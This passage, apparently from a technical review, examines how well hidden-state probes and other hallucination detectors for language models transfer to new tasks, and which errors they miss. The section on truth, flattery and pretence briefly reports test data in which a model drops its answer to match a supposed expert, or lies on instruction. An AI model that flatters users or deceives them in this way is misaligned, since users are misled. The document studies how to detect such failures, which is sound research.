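The rule's 0.71 is the probability that it ranks a random hallucinated answer as riskier than a random supported one, with ties counted as half. Data-to-text accounts for 54% of the hallucinated answers (123 of 226) but only 12% of the supported ones (27 of 224). The rule orders a pair correctly when only the hallucinated answer is from data-to-text, which happens in about 48% of pairs (0.54 × 0.88). It orders a pair wrongly when only the supported answer is from data-to-text, which happens in about 5% (0.46 × 0.12). In the remaining 47%, both answers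 get the same verdict, so the total is 48% plus half of 47%, or about 71%.

A detector can learn this rule without anyone intending it, because training rewards any feature that correlates with the label. The data-to-text prompts all contain JSON, a data format full of brackets and field names. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden states of Llama-2-7B that recognised JSON prompts perfectly (AUC 1.0). ReDeEP's scores seem to benefit from this difference between tasks, since its AUC over all the answers (0.73) is higher than in any single task. Within data-to-text its AUC is 0.40, which is worse than chance, and an operator whose system only writes business descriptions would get that lower figure.

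The researchers tested transfer on SQuAD, a set of questions about short Wikipedia passages. The model answered the questions, and a larger model, Llama-3-70B, compared each answer with the reference. Detectors fitted on all of RAGTruth had AUCs of 0.48 to 0.55 on these answers. A linear probe's AUC fell from 0.80 on RAGTruth to 0.51 on SQuAD. Transfer between tasks within RAGTruth was no easier, and a linear probe trained on one task and tested on another had an AUC between 0.45 and 0.56. ReDeEP, which has settings to tune instead of weights to train, had an AUC of 0.62 on a third data set, Dolly, with settings tuned for Dolly, but 0.50 with the settings for RAGTruth.

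Some of these figures may be too pessimistic. In five of the six moves between tasks, one of the simpler detectors flagged every answer and had an AUC of exactly 0.5. This happens when the AUC is calculated from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores, because identical verdicts make every pair a tie. The underlying scores could still have ranked the answers usefully, with the threshold in the wrong place. However, the results for ReDeEP and SAPLMA, an earlier probe, do not show this pattern, and their AUCs on SQuAD were only 0.52 and 0.55.

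Like RAGTruth, HaluEval has a shortcut, because ChatGPT wrote its false answers and they differ in wording from the true ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) report in *PARALLAX* that a baseline using only the wording reached an AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval. Their own hidden-state probe scored 0.96 on the answers supplied with HaluEval, but 0.62 when the model under test wrote its own. They found similar flaws, of varying severity, in four of the six benchmarks they examined.

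### Labels that leave no shortcut in the answer

If shortcuts cause the failures, removing them should improve transfer. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) tried to remove them by changing what the probe predicts. They add "True" or "False" after the model's answer, and the probe predicts whether that word fits. For example, if the model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" in one sample and "Sydney" in another, "True" fits the first answer and "False" fits the second.

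| Answer | Added word | Class | Does the word fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | True | Correct, labelled true (CT) | Yes |
| Canberra | False | Correct, labelled false (CF) | No |
| Sydney | True | Wrong, labelled true (WT) | No |
| Sydney | False | Wrong, labelled false (WF) | Yes |

The training data contain equal numbers of all four classes, so right and wrong answers each have the target "yes" half the time. The length, topic or phrasing of an answer therefore can't predict the target by itself, and neither can the added word. An ordinary probe could learn that long answers tend to be wrong, but this probe has to combine something about the answer with the added word to beat chance.

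Bhandari and colleagues took 20,000 questions from TriviaQA, sampled 32 answers to each, and trained a small multi-layer network on the hidden state at the added word. Without retraining the network, they tested it on questions from HaluEval and from PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. The models wrote their own answers to the HaluEval questions, so the network could not use ChatGPT's wording as a clue. For comparison, they trained ordinary probes to predict whether an answer was right from its last token.

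| Model | TriviaQA, four-class | TriviaQA, ordinary | HaluEval, four-class | HaluEval, ordinary | PopQA, four-class | PopQA, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

On Gemma and Llama, the ordinary probe was better on TriviaQA and worse on both new data sets, as expected if it had learned shortcuts specific to TriviaQA. The Qwen results are harder to interpret because the ordinary probe was already weaker on TriviaQA. PopQA also has noisier labels, because the models often responded to its ambiguous questions by asking for clarification, which the automatic marking counted as wrong.

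Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of probe read the hidden state at different tokens, so the gain may come partly from the position and not from the labels. They also raise the more serious concern that the network may still use a shortcut by combining it with the added word. Suppose 70% of short answers are right and 70% of long ones are wrong. A network that outputs "yes" for a short answer followed by "True" and for a long answer followed by "False" will be correct 70% of the time, with no information about truth.

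A linear probe can't apply that rule by itself because it adds up separate contributions. It can use the combination only if the language model has already computed it. The strongest type of linear probe on TriviaQA had AUCs of 0.63 to 0.70 on HaluEval and 0.56 to 0.66 on PopQA. These scores are lower, but they are better evidence that the language model represents something about correctness that carries over to new questions.

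*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes another detector trained on TriviaQA, which measures how hidden states respond when the input is disturbed. It performed similarly on a larger change of task. Applied unchanged to DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, it had an average AUC of about 0.72 and a best of 0.85, and every version scored above chance.

The four-class probe doesn't fit easily into a live system because it scores only whole answers, after the system has appended a word and run the model over it. When Bhandari and colleagues applied the trained probe to the end of the answer without the extra word, its AUC was 0.70 on Gemma but indistinguishable from chance on Llama and Qwen, even though the questions still came from TriviaQA.

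### Checking an answer against its document

Detecting hallucinations is easier when the detector has access to the relevant document. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) feeds the document, the question and the finished answer to a separate open model, the "observer", which generates no text. A program averages the observer's middle-layer hidden states over the answer's tokens, reduces the average to 512 numbers, and passes them to a linear probe that estimates whether any part of the answer lacks support.

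Because the observer needs only text, the probe can check closed models. Using an observer also avoids moving probes between models, whose hidden states use different internal coordinates. When a pilot study in *CHORD* (2026) applied three types of trained detector directly to the hidden states of other models of the same size, their performance fell to near chance. With an observer, the coordinates stay the same whichever model wrote the answer, as they did in the cross-model tests of Obeso and colleagues. Leaving one of the six RAGTruth models out of training lowered the Grounding Probe's AUC by at most about 0.02, though all six models date from 2023.

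Rathmayr and colleagues trained their probes on 15,090 RAGTruth answers, then tested them on other RAGTruth answers and on HaluEval. The ranges cover four observer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

| Task | AUC on RAGTruth | AUC on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.86–0.87 | 0.84–0.94 |
| Summaries | 0.77–0.84 | 0.64–0.70 |
| Data-to-text | 0.86–0.88 | No such task |
| Dialogue | No such task | 0.68–0.80 |

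The probe still did well on question answering, where AUC was higher on HaluEval than on RAGTruth for three of the four observers. It had not been trained on dialogue, which may explain its lower score there. On summaries, AUC fell by 0.10 to 0.17 even though the training data included summaries, so training a detector on a task does not reliably indicate whether it will transfer to another data set for the same task.

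The high score on question answering may partly reflect how HaluEval was built. The probe never trained on HaluEval, so it could not have learned ChatGPT's style from that data set. But it might benefit from a cue that both data sets share, such as answer length. On RAGTruth's question-answering task, ranking the answers by length alone gives an AUC of 0.71. Across all of RAGTruth, comparing only answers of similar length lowered the probe's AUC slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881. The same comparison on HaluEval would show whether length matters there.

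These results also conflict with those of Hussain and Kantarcioglu, who concluded that all 22 of their detectors were close to chance on RAGTruth, although one AUC in their results, 0.78, contradicts this. They used only 500 RAGTruth answers, 400 of them for training, while one of their probes had 49,164 inputs. With so many inputs and so few examples, a probe can fit its training data without learning anything general. Rathmayr and colleagues had nearly 40 times as many examples and still found that, at the default setting, a probe without the reduction to 512 numbers memorised its training answers. The near-chance results are therefore better explained by the small amount of data than by RAGTruth itself.

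### A new subject or a new task

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested whether a detector based on "hallucination neurons" still works when it is moved to a new subject, such as from general questions to law or finance. A neuron is a single unit inside a layer of the network, and earlier work had found that fewer than 0.1% of them were enough to predict hallucination. The method multiplies each neuron's activation by the size of its outgoing weights. A classifier that favours few inputs then selects the neurons that best separate right answers from wrong ones.

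Vaddi and Vaddi trained such a classifier on each of six subjects, for five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and tested each classifier on all six subjects. The average AUC was 0.783 on the subject the classifier was trained on and 0.563 on the others. The table shows the AUCs averaged over the five models, with the training subject on the left.

| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
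|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Legal | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Financial | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Science | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Moral | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Code | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different subjects, but the task also changes with the subject. The general questions ask for a fact, the financial ones for the sentiment of a sentence, the moral ones for a judgement, and the code ones for whether a program has a security flaw. Any wrong answer counts as a hallucination, whether the model invents a fact or misreads a sentiment. Legal and science questions transferred best to each other, which the researchers attribute to similar reasoning. However, both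 sets are also multiple-choice, which might explain the result equally well.

Format could also explain the worst transfers. On one model, a classifier trained on code had an AUC of 0.21 on moral questions, meaning that it usually rated right answers as more likely to be wrong than wrong ones. Vaddi and Vaddi attribute this to neurons with opposite roles in the two subjects. A simpler possible explanation is that the classifier learned which answer the model had given. If the model's errors on code are mostly "yes" answers that report flaws in sound programs, the classifier could learn to flag "yes". It would then tend to flag right answers on moral questions if the model's errors there are mostly "no". Small samples may also contribute, since some tests had as few as 26 questions.

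The results are much better when the subject changes but the task does not. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, trained the same type of classifier on three sets of short factual questions: TriviaQA, the biomedical set BioASQ, and NQ-Open, which contains questions people typed into a search engine. They tested each classifier on the two sets it was not trained on, and all six AUCs were above chance, from 0.63 to 0.87. The classifier trained on TriviaQA did better on biomedical questions (0.87) than on TriviaQA itself (0.81). Min and colleagues' detector also carried over from mathematics to physics and finance, but it did worse on program code.

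The two studies are not fully comparable, because Cavus and colleagues left out questions the model got right only some of the time. Leaving these out tends to raise the AUC, as it did in Obeso and colleagues' TriviaQA test. The BioASQ classifier had the best AUC on its own questions (0.97) but the worst on the other two sets (0.63 and 0.65), so a high score on familiar data may not carry over to new data.

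Cavus and colleagues also found that the neurons selected for each data set overlapped only partly. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four, far more than expected by chance, and TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one. BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none, yet classifiers trained on one and tested on the other reached AUCs of 0.65 and 0.81. This happened because many neurons carry nearly the same information. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons the method had not selected, so its choice among them was partly arbitrary. Finding different neurons in two subjects therefore does not prove that the signals differ.

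### Truth, flattery and pretence

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that a model's hidden states contain many signals of truth. Some would apply to all kinds of statement, some to a few kinds and some to only one. A probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a mixture of these signals, and how well it works on other kinds depends on how much of the mixture is general.

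Ying and colleagues tested linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B with true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on and transferred well to the other four. The probes failed on two further data sets, with AUCs of about 0.55. One contained flattering answers, in which the model dropped its original answer to a science question and adopted the one preferred by a supposed expert. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user expected false statements, so the researchers counted the true ones as lies.

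A probe trained on the second of these data sets had an AUC of 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds because it had learned to give true statements high scores for lying. Reversing its scores would give an AUC of 0.72. A probe's scores can thus contain information about truth in a new setting and still mislead anyone who uses them unadjusted.

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the kinds together, and it did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. All the kinds must therefore share a signal, even though probes trained on one kind often missed it. This shows that one detector can cover many known kinds of input. But the joint probe was trained on examples of every kind it was tested on, so the result doesn't show how well it would do on a new kind. Ying and colleagues warn that "coverage is never guaranteed", referring to the range of deceptions in the training data.

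They also report that a geometric measure predicts transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). For two probes with weights a and b, and a matrix Σ that records how the hidden states of the test data vary together, the similarity is

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data before the scores are converted to probabilities. The strong relationship is unsurprising, because a probe trained on the target data is nearly perfect there, so any probe that gives similar scores will also do well. The correlation also can't be used to predict transfer to unlabelled data, because calculating it requires a probe already trained on the target.

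This study relates only indirectly to hallucination. Its data consist mostly of statements whose truth value the model probably encodes, and of lies that contradict the model's earlier output. When a model makes up a court case, it may not encode any correct answer for a probe to detect.

### Which explanations survive

Shortcuts in the labels explain the clearest failures. Dubanowska and colleagues reproduced most of ReDeEP's score from the task alone, and Bhandari and colleagues improved transfer when they removed the simplest shortcuts. But these shortcuts don't explain every failure. The Grounding Probes had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.88 within single tasks, where knowing the task is no help, and still did much worse on HaluEval's summaries.

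Differences in the definition of hallucination also matter, though no one has isolated their effect. RAGTruth's annotators judged whether the document supported a statement, while the SQuAD test checked answers against a reference, so moving a detector from one to the other changed the definition as well as the text. Rathmayr and colleagues trained some probes on quiz answers labelled right or wrong, with no document, and tested them on RAGTruth. These probes had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.72, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for probes trained on RAGTruth's own labels, even though the quiz-trained probes had at least six times as many training examples. The two sets of probes also differed in other ways, and adjusting for the largest of these differences narrowed the gap to between 0.08 and 0.21. Isolating the effect of the definition would require labelling the same answers under both definitions.

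There is good evidence that narrow training data is a cause of poor transfer, but adding a little variety does not solve the problem. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) trained detectors on two of three data sets (quiz questions, school mathematics and medical examinations) and tested them on the third, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.63. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Junteng Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on more than 40 data sets transferred well. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) also treats the make-up of the training data as the main difference between the eight earlier linear probes it compares. Even a familiar statement can become a new input if its presentation changes. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), truth probes lost accuracy after superficial changes to the input, across several model families and data sets.

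A better type of probe seems to help mainly on familiar data. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that simple linear probes matched or beat twelve more complex designs on paired true and false examples. Bhandari and colleagues got better results from a multi-layer network, but their four-class target puts linear probes at a disadvantage because they can't combine the answer with the added word. Neither result shows which type transfers best. Mrykhin and Malykh's probe raised AUC by up to 0.11 on familiar questions, but on unseen mathematics it scored 0.52, while a plain linear probe scored 0.57. Dubanowska and colleagues tried linear and non-linear detectors, and all of them failed on SQuAD.

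Detectors that don't use hidden states can have the same problem. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) compared methods for marking unsupported passages on 6,461 human-labelled examples from six tasks. Detectors fine-tuned on one kind of data often did well on it but worse on other kinds, while language models prompted to reason about the text were more consistent across tasks. However, this prompting is slower.

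Three studies provide evidence against the most pessimistic explanation, which is that models have no general signal of correctness for a detector to find. In all three, even linear probes did better than chance on some data they had not trained on. This evidence applies at least to short factual questions (Bhandari and colleagues; Cavus and colleagues) and to simple statements (Ying and colleagues). The results of Dubanowska and colleagues and of Vaddi and Vaddi are compatible with a general signal that their detectors failed to isolate. It remains unproved that such a signal is strong enough to work on long answers and unfamiliar tasks without new training data.

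### What an AUC near 0.7 is worth

Many of the better transfer results are AUCs close to 0.7. We can estimate what this means for a user by assuming that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.90 then corresponds to a recall of 70% at a false positive rate of 10%, close to the 72% that Obeso and colleagues measured for their LoRA probe at that AUC. The table shows the same calculation for lower AUCs, with precision based on a base rate of 10%.

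| AUC | Recall when 10% of correct items are flagged | Precision | Correct items flagged to catch 80% of hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 14% | 14% | 73% |
| 0.70 | 29% | 25% | 54% |
| 0.80 | 46% | 34% | 36% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 44% | 17% |

In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 case citations are invented. With an AUC of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 10%, a detector flags about 29 of the invented citations and 90 of the real ones. It misses the other 71 invented citations, so a user who assumed that unflagged citations were real would often be wrong. Setting the detector to block 80 of the invented citations would also block more than half of the 900 real ones. The detector has some value for choosing what to check first. A librarian who looked up the 119 flagged citations would find about 29 invented ones, compared with 12 in a random selection of the same size.

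Even this modest use requires a threshold that suits the new data. When Cavus and colleagues applied the BioASQ classifier to NQ-Open, its scores ranked answers better than chance, with an AUC of 0.65. At the default threshold, however, its flags were no better than guessing, with an accuracy of exactly 50% averaged over right and wrong answers.

An operator also can't assume that the AUC will be 0.7. In these studies it ranged from 0.21 to 0.94 on new data, and neither the subject nor the name of the task reliably predicted the result. Measuring the AUC requires labelled answers from the new source. With 100 hallucinated and 100 correct answers, an AUC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.07. If 10% of answers are hallucinated, someone would have to check about 1,000 answers to find 100 hallucinations. The same labels could also help train a detector for the new source.

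## Which errors a token-level detector misses

A detector can have a good AUC and still miss one kind of error almost completely, because AUC averages over every error in a test set. Token-level detectors work best when the error is in a particular word and the model spread its probability over several candidates for that word. They are therefore weak on false links between real names, confident mistakes, the later words of a false passage, and omissions.

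### False links between real names

Suppose the chatbot tells the tenant, "In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that a tenant may withhold rent while the heating is broken." The case, the court and the year are real, but the case was about an alleged snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The error is in linking the rule to this case. An annotator could reasonably mark the case name, the rule or the whole sentence, and a detector that has learned to recognise invented names would miss the error because the sentence contains none.

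Obeso and colleagues call false links between names the core limitation of their method. When their annotator could not trace an error to one name, it sometimes marked the whole phrase or clause, so their training data contain some false links. But they do not score these errors separately in their main results, and the 72% recall on long answers may not hold for them.

Few studies directly measure which errors token-level detectors miss. *GLSim* (2025), a study of models that describe images, notes the lack of comprehensive benchmarks for token-level detection of relational errors, such as saying a cat is on a table when it is underneath. In a small test on captions for 500 images, its detector averaged its scores over whole phrases, such as "a cat sitting on a table", and did better than the methods it was compared with. Scoring phrases may therefore help, although this detector could use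 the image as evidence, which a text-only detector can't.

A model can also connect two facts wrongly even when it knows both. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports an experiment in which models chose between two candidates and separately answered the two factual questions that settle the choice. One configuration of Claude answered both factual questions correctly for 76% of the items, yet chose wrongly on 19% of those. Checking each fact in isolation would have found nothing wrong in these cases, which made up 61% of all the model's errors.

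### Errors the model makes with confidence

Barack Obama lived in Chicago for years, and the two names often occur together. A model that writes "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" may be following that association, with the same strong signals it would show for a true statement. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true.

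To test the argument, researchers gave two models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, 12,293 sentences to complete about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. They then blocked attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens, from the person's name to the point where the model answers. If the predicted answer changed a lot, the model had been relying on the name. They classed a wrong answer as "associated" if blocking attention changed the prediction more than it did on average for correct answers, and as "unassociated" otherwise. Llama produced 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

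A probe on Llama's last token had an AUC of 0.93 for unassociated errors and 0.69 for associated ones. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 87% of the unassociated errors and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers.

Some of this difference comes from the sorting rule, which selects wrong answers that depend on the name about as much as correct ones do. However, the AUC also fell from 0.84 to 0.62 when Cheang and colleagues scored answers by the consistency of five samples, which does not involve measuring attention. Associated errors made up about 1% of Llama's errors on the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 29% on the most-viewed, so a test on obscure people would contain few of them.

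Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sorted errors by whether the model repeated them. For each question a model had got wrong, they drew 15 more answers and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. Semantic entropy had an AUC between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors. This result follows nearly by definition, because semantic entropy measures variation in meaning and these errors were chosen for their lack of it. The drop in probe performance is more informative. Probes had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on the others. When Tan and colleagues trained the probes on one data set and tested them on another, the AUCs on self-consistent errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79.

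Probes did better in *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026), a study of numerical questions about company filings. Wang sampled eight more answers to each question and called an answer confident if all eight agreed with it. On FinQA, the larger of the two data sets, between 15% and 23% of confident answers were wrong. Wang then compared confident wrong answers only with confident right ones, so agreement between samples could not help to tell them apart. Probes still had AUCs of 0.70 to 0.77, while the best of the signals from the model's output, such as token probability or the model's own true-or-false judgement, reached only 0.55 to 0.62.

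| Study | Signal | AUC on confident errors | AUC on other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheang and colleagues | Hidden-state probe, last token | 0.63–0.69 | 0.92–0.93 |
| Cheang and colleagues | Token probability | 0.46–0.49 | 0.86–0.89 |
| Tan and colleagues | Hidden-state probe | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Tan and colleagues | Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Wang, FinQA | Hidden-state probe | 0.70–0.77 | 0.72–0.73 |
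| Wang, FinQA | Best single output signal | 0.55–0.62 | 0.65–0.68 |

All three studies found that hidden states carry some information about confident errors, and more than the output does, but they differ on how much. An AUC of 0.77 is also less impressive than it looks, because the same kind of probe reached 0.625 in a pilot on a network with random weights, presumably from surface features of the text. Wang's probes also transferred poorly between FinQA and the second set of financial questions. Their AUC fell by 0.07 to 0.16 and was usually lower than that of the target set's own output signals.

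Some of the disagreement may come from using one name for different failures. A model that learned a falsehood in training may hold no correct answer to conflict with the wrong one, whereas a model that can produce the right answer under other conditions may have a conflict to detect. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied the second case. They kept questions that a model reliably answered correctly when asked directly, then looked for ordinary rewordings of the prompt that led it to a wrong answer. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the data set and the measure of certainty.

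Simhi and colleagues tested the distinction by adding a vector that shifts the model's hidden states towards those of correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on facts the model could recall, and 5% to 7% of those on facts it could not. Probes for the first type of error also kept nearly all their accuracy when the prompt style changed. In a synthetic task with about 50 possible answers, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe to recover the correct value in trials where the model had answered wrongly. The probe succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. For errors of this sort, the hidden states can therefore contain the right answer even when the output is wrong.

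An operator can't tell from repetition alone which failure has occurred. *When the Wrong Key Wins* does not treat a stable error as proof of false knowledge, since a misleading retrieved passage can also produce one. It removes the passage and checks whether the model then answers correctly. Another check is to reword the question, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that some rewording corrects from errors that persist under every rewording. Confusingly, it calls the second group "confabulations", the word Farquhar and colleagues use for answers that change from one sample to the next.

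A second model can help because models tend to be confidently wrong about different things. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues fed each answer through a second model and combined probes on both models, which raised AUC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. Much of the gain seems to depend on the second model's size. On one set of answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, second models with 3 billion parameters raised AUC from 0.83 to at most 0.85, while one with 70 billion parameters raised it to 0.88. The operator of a leading model would not have a much larger model to use as the second one.

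### The later words of a false passage

Suppose a model writes that a scientist "studied at Leiden University in the Netherlands" when she studied somewhere else. At the start of "Leiden", Utrecht, Oxford and several others may also have been candidates. Once the model has written "Le", the rest of the name and the country are close to certain because they follow naturally from the false beginning.

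Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, computed the entropy of the token probabilities for four models' answers in RAGTruth and compared hallucinated tokens with sound ones, position by position. Detection of the first token in a false passage had an AUC close to 0.8. For later tokens, the AUC was barely above 0.5 with every probability-based signal they tested. The median false passage was six to eight tokens long, so most of its tokens carried almost no usable signal. The first-token result was an average and varied heavily between answers.

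Hidden states keep more of the signal, perhaps because each one draws on the text before it. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained detectors to label each token as the start of a false passage, the continuation of one, or neither. On answers from SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, AUC was about 0.90 for first tokens and 0.72 to 0.74 for later ones. On TinyLlama, another small model, the F1 of 0.80 for later tokens overstates how easy they are to find, because 57% of all tokens in that test were continuations and labelling every token that way would have given an F1 of 0.73.

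First tokens are also rare, which limits a detector even when its signal is strong. They made up 2.4% of the tokens in the SmolLM2 test. The most precise version was right 54% of the time when it flagged a first token, and it found only 23% of them.

A detector that starts mid-sentence can miss the strongest evidence of an error. This could happen if a system scores text in separate blocks, or starts checking only after the answer is under way. If it missed the "Le" in "Leiden", a detector based on token probabilities would score only "iden University in the Netherlands", all of which is highly predictable. A detector that uses hidden states would lose less evidence, provided that the model had processed the whole text.

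Averaging token scores can also hide an error. If the first of eight tokens scores 0.9 and the other seven score 0.15, the average is 0.24, well below a threshold of 0.5. Taking the highest score, as Obeso and colleagues do for each name, gives 0.9, which passes the threshold. But it also makes false alarms more likely in long answers. If each correct token had an independent 1% chance of passing the threshold, about 70% of entirely correct 120-token answers would contain at least one flag.

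The best place to detect an error is not always where it starts. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes did best at the exact tokens that state the answer. Finding those tokens requires the correct answer, which a live system doesn't have. The paper therefore uses the last token of the first sentence instead, because models often give their answer early.

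In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) measured how long several detectors took to react as they read 2,700 RAGTruth answers from left to right. He set their thresholds to allow one false alarm per 100 sound tokens. Every detector caught fewer than a third of the points where a hallucination began. The best detectors' alarms came 11 to 13 tokens late on average, and the average false passage was about 11 tokens long, so the reader of a streamed answer would usually have seen the whole error before the alarm. The allowance for false alarms was also generous, since at about 120 tokens per answer it permits roughly one in every sound answer.

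### What the answer leaves out

Now suppose the chatbot correctly tells the tenant that local law allows tenants to withhold rent for serious disrepair, but leaves out that they must first give the landlord written notice. The tenant could lose their home by following this advice. A token-level detector would miss the omission because it scores only the tokens in the answer, and the answer contains no false statement.

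Token-level detectors can miss omissions, and one reason is how their data sets are labelled. RAGTruth has four categories of hallucination, which Snel and Oh list as evident and subtle conflicts with the source and evident and subtle additions of baseless information. All four describe something the model wrote. The other token-level data sets described so far, such as HaDes and LongFact++, also label words in the text, so a detector could score perfectly on any of these data sets without ever detecting an omission.

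Scoring the whole answer might do better in principle. *CORTEX* gives each answer the score of its highest-scoring token, and suggests, from the strong results of some rival methods, that judging whole answers may require signals beyond single tokens. But its labels also concern unsupported statements, not omissions. To recognise that the notice requirement is missing, a checker needs to know what the answer should contain, for example from a statute, a retrieved document or a housing lawyer's checklist. If it has a document, it would have to check whether the answer includes the document's important points. The usual check only tests whether the document supports each sentence in the answer, so an answer can pass even if it omits the most important point.

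### How an average hides a blind spot

Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, measured the effect of mixing easy and hard errors in one score. They asked four models factual questions from three data sets, sampled three answers to each, and counted a question as hallucinated if none of the three contained the correct answer. They called the hallucination a "Ghost" if at least two of the wrong answers agreed and "Flickering" if all three differed. In one Ghost, a model asked which sport Masahito Noto plays answered "baseball" three times, when the correct answer is football.

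Disagreement between the samples separated Flickering errors from correct answers with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.96, but the AUCs for Ghosts were only 0.34 to 0.55. Darshan and colleagues point out that this difference is largely circular, because agreement also defines the groups. They therefore kept the groups fixed and scored the answers by differences in wording and in overall meaning. The gap between the two error types shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29, but Flickering errors remained easier to detect in all 12 combinations of model and data set.

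They also built a fuller detector with 36 features, including agreement between samples and properties of the question. They tested it only on LLaDA, a diffusion model, which starts from masked text and fills in the tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right. The table gives its recall at a threshold that let it flag up to 30% of correct answers.

| Data set | Recall, Ghost | Recall, Flickering |
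|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 58% | 92% |
| HotpotQA | 63% | 85% |
| PopQA | 84% | 94% |

Ghosts can be detected, but only by accepting many false alarms. On TriviaQA, the detector caught 66% of all hallucinations. At that recall and a 30% false positive rate, only one flag in five would be correct if 10% of answers were wrong.

The frequency of Ghosts is less certain. They made up between 16% and 77% of hallucinations, depending on the model and data set, but a stricter test of whether two answers mean the same thing cut LLaDA's share on TriviaQA from 77% to 44%. Not all Ghosts are confident falsehoods. The example given for Llama-3.1-8B is a repeated statement that the model cannot determine the answer.

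When a test set contains two kinds of error, the overall AUC is an average of the separate AUCs, weighted by how common each kind is:

overall AUC = share of kind 1 × AUC for kind 1 + share of kind 2 × AUC for kind 2

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 statements about case law, 900 are sound and 100 are false. Of the false ones, 85 cite an invented case and 15 attach a real case to the wrong rule. A detector recognises the invented cases very well but scores the 15 misused real cases exactly as it scores sound statements. The table shows the detector's results at a threshold that flags 5% of sound statements, again assuming bell-shaped scores.

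| Error | Number | AUC | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 85 | 0.98 | 76 |
| Real case, wrong rule | 15 | 0.50 | 1 |
| All errors | 100 | 0.91 | 77 |

The detector's AUC of 0.91 and recall of 77% would compare well with almost any result in the literature, but it misses 14 of the 15 false links. The bottom row alone doesn't show this.

The average also changes with the model. If a newer model invented only 15 cases and still made 15 false links, the same detector's AUC would fall to 0.74, even though it was no worse at detecting either kind of error. A similar shift may occur as models improve. Tan and colleagues found that, on science questions across models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors were much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly.

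### What an incomplete detector is still good for

The errors a detector misses don't make its correct flags less useful. A detector that finds invented cases but misses false links still protects the tenant from invented cases.

Wang argues that a firm that can check only some of its model's answers can use the probe to choose which ones. Reviewers who checked the 20% of Qwen3-8B's FinQA answers that the probe rated most suspicious would find 45% of the errors, compared with 37% if they ranked answers by the model's own true-or-false judgement and 20% if they picked at random. Wang says the probe helps prioritise review but does not certify the unchecked answers.

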